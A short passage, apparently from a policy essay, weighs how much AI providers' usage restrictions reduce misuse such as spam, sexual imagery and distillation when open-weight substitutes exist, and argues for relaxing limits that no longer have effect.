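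| Spam and simple fraud | Open-weight models that already write well enough | Very small |
| Sexual images by committed forum users | Adapted open-weight image models | Very small |
| Sexual images made on a whim | Nudifier apps | Possibly substantial, but unmeasured |
| Distillation of a leading model | Another leading hosted model | Substantial only if rivals also restrict it |

Unlike fraudsters, distillers want the outputs of the strongest models, because training on outputs from a rival's leading model improves their own model more than training on those from an open-weight model that is months behind.

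Restrictions on hacking become less useful as open-weight models catch up. Once anyone can download a model that does the same work, restricting the older hosted model mainly hinders honest customers. The provider could then relax that limit and apply strict limits to newer abilities that have no good substitute yet.
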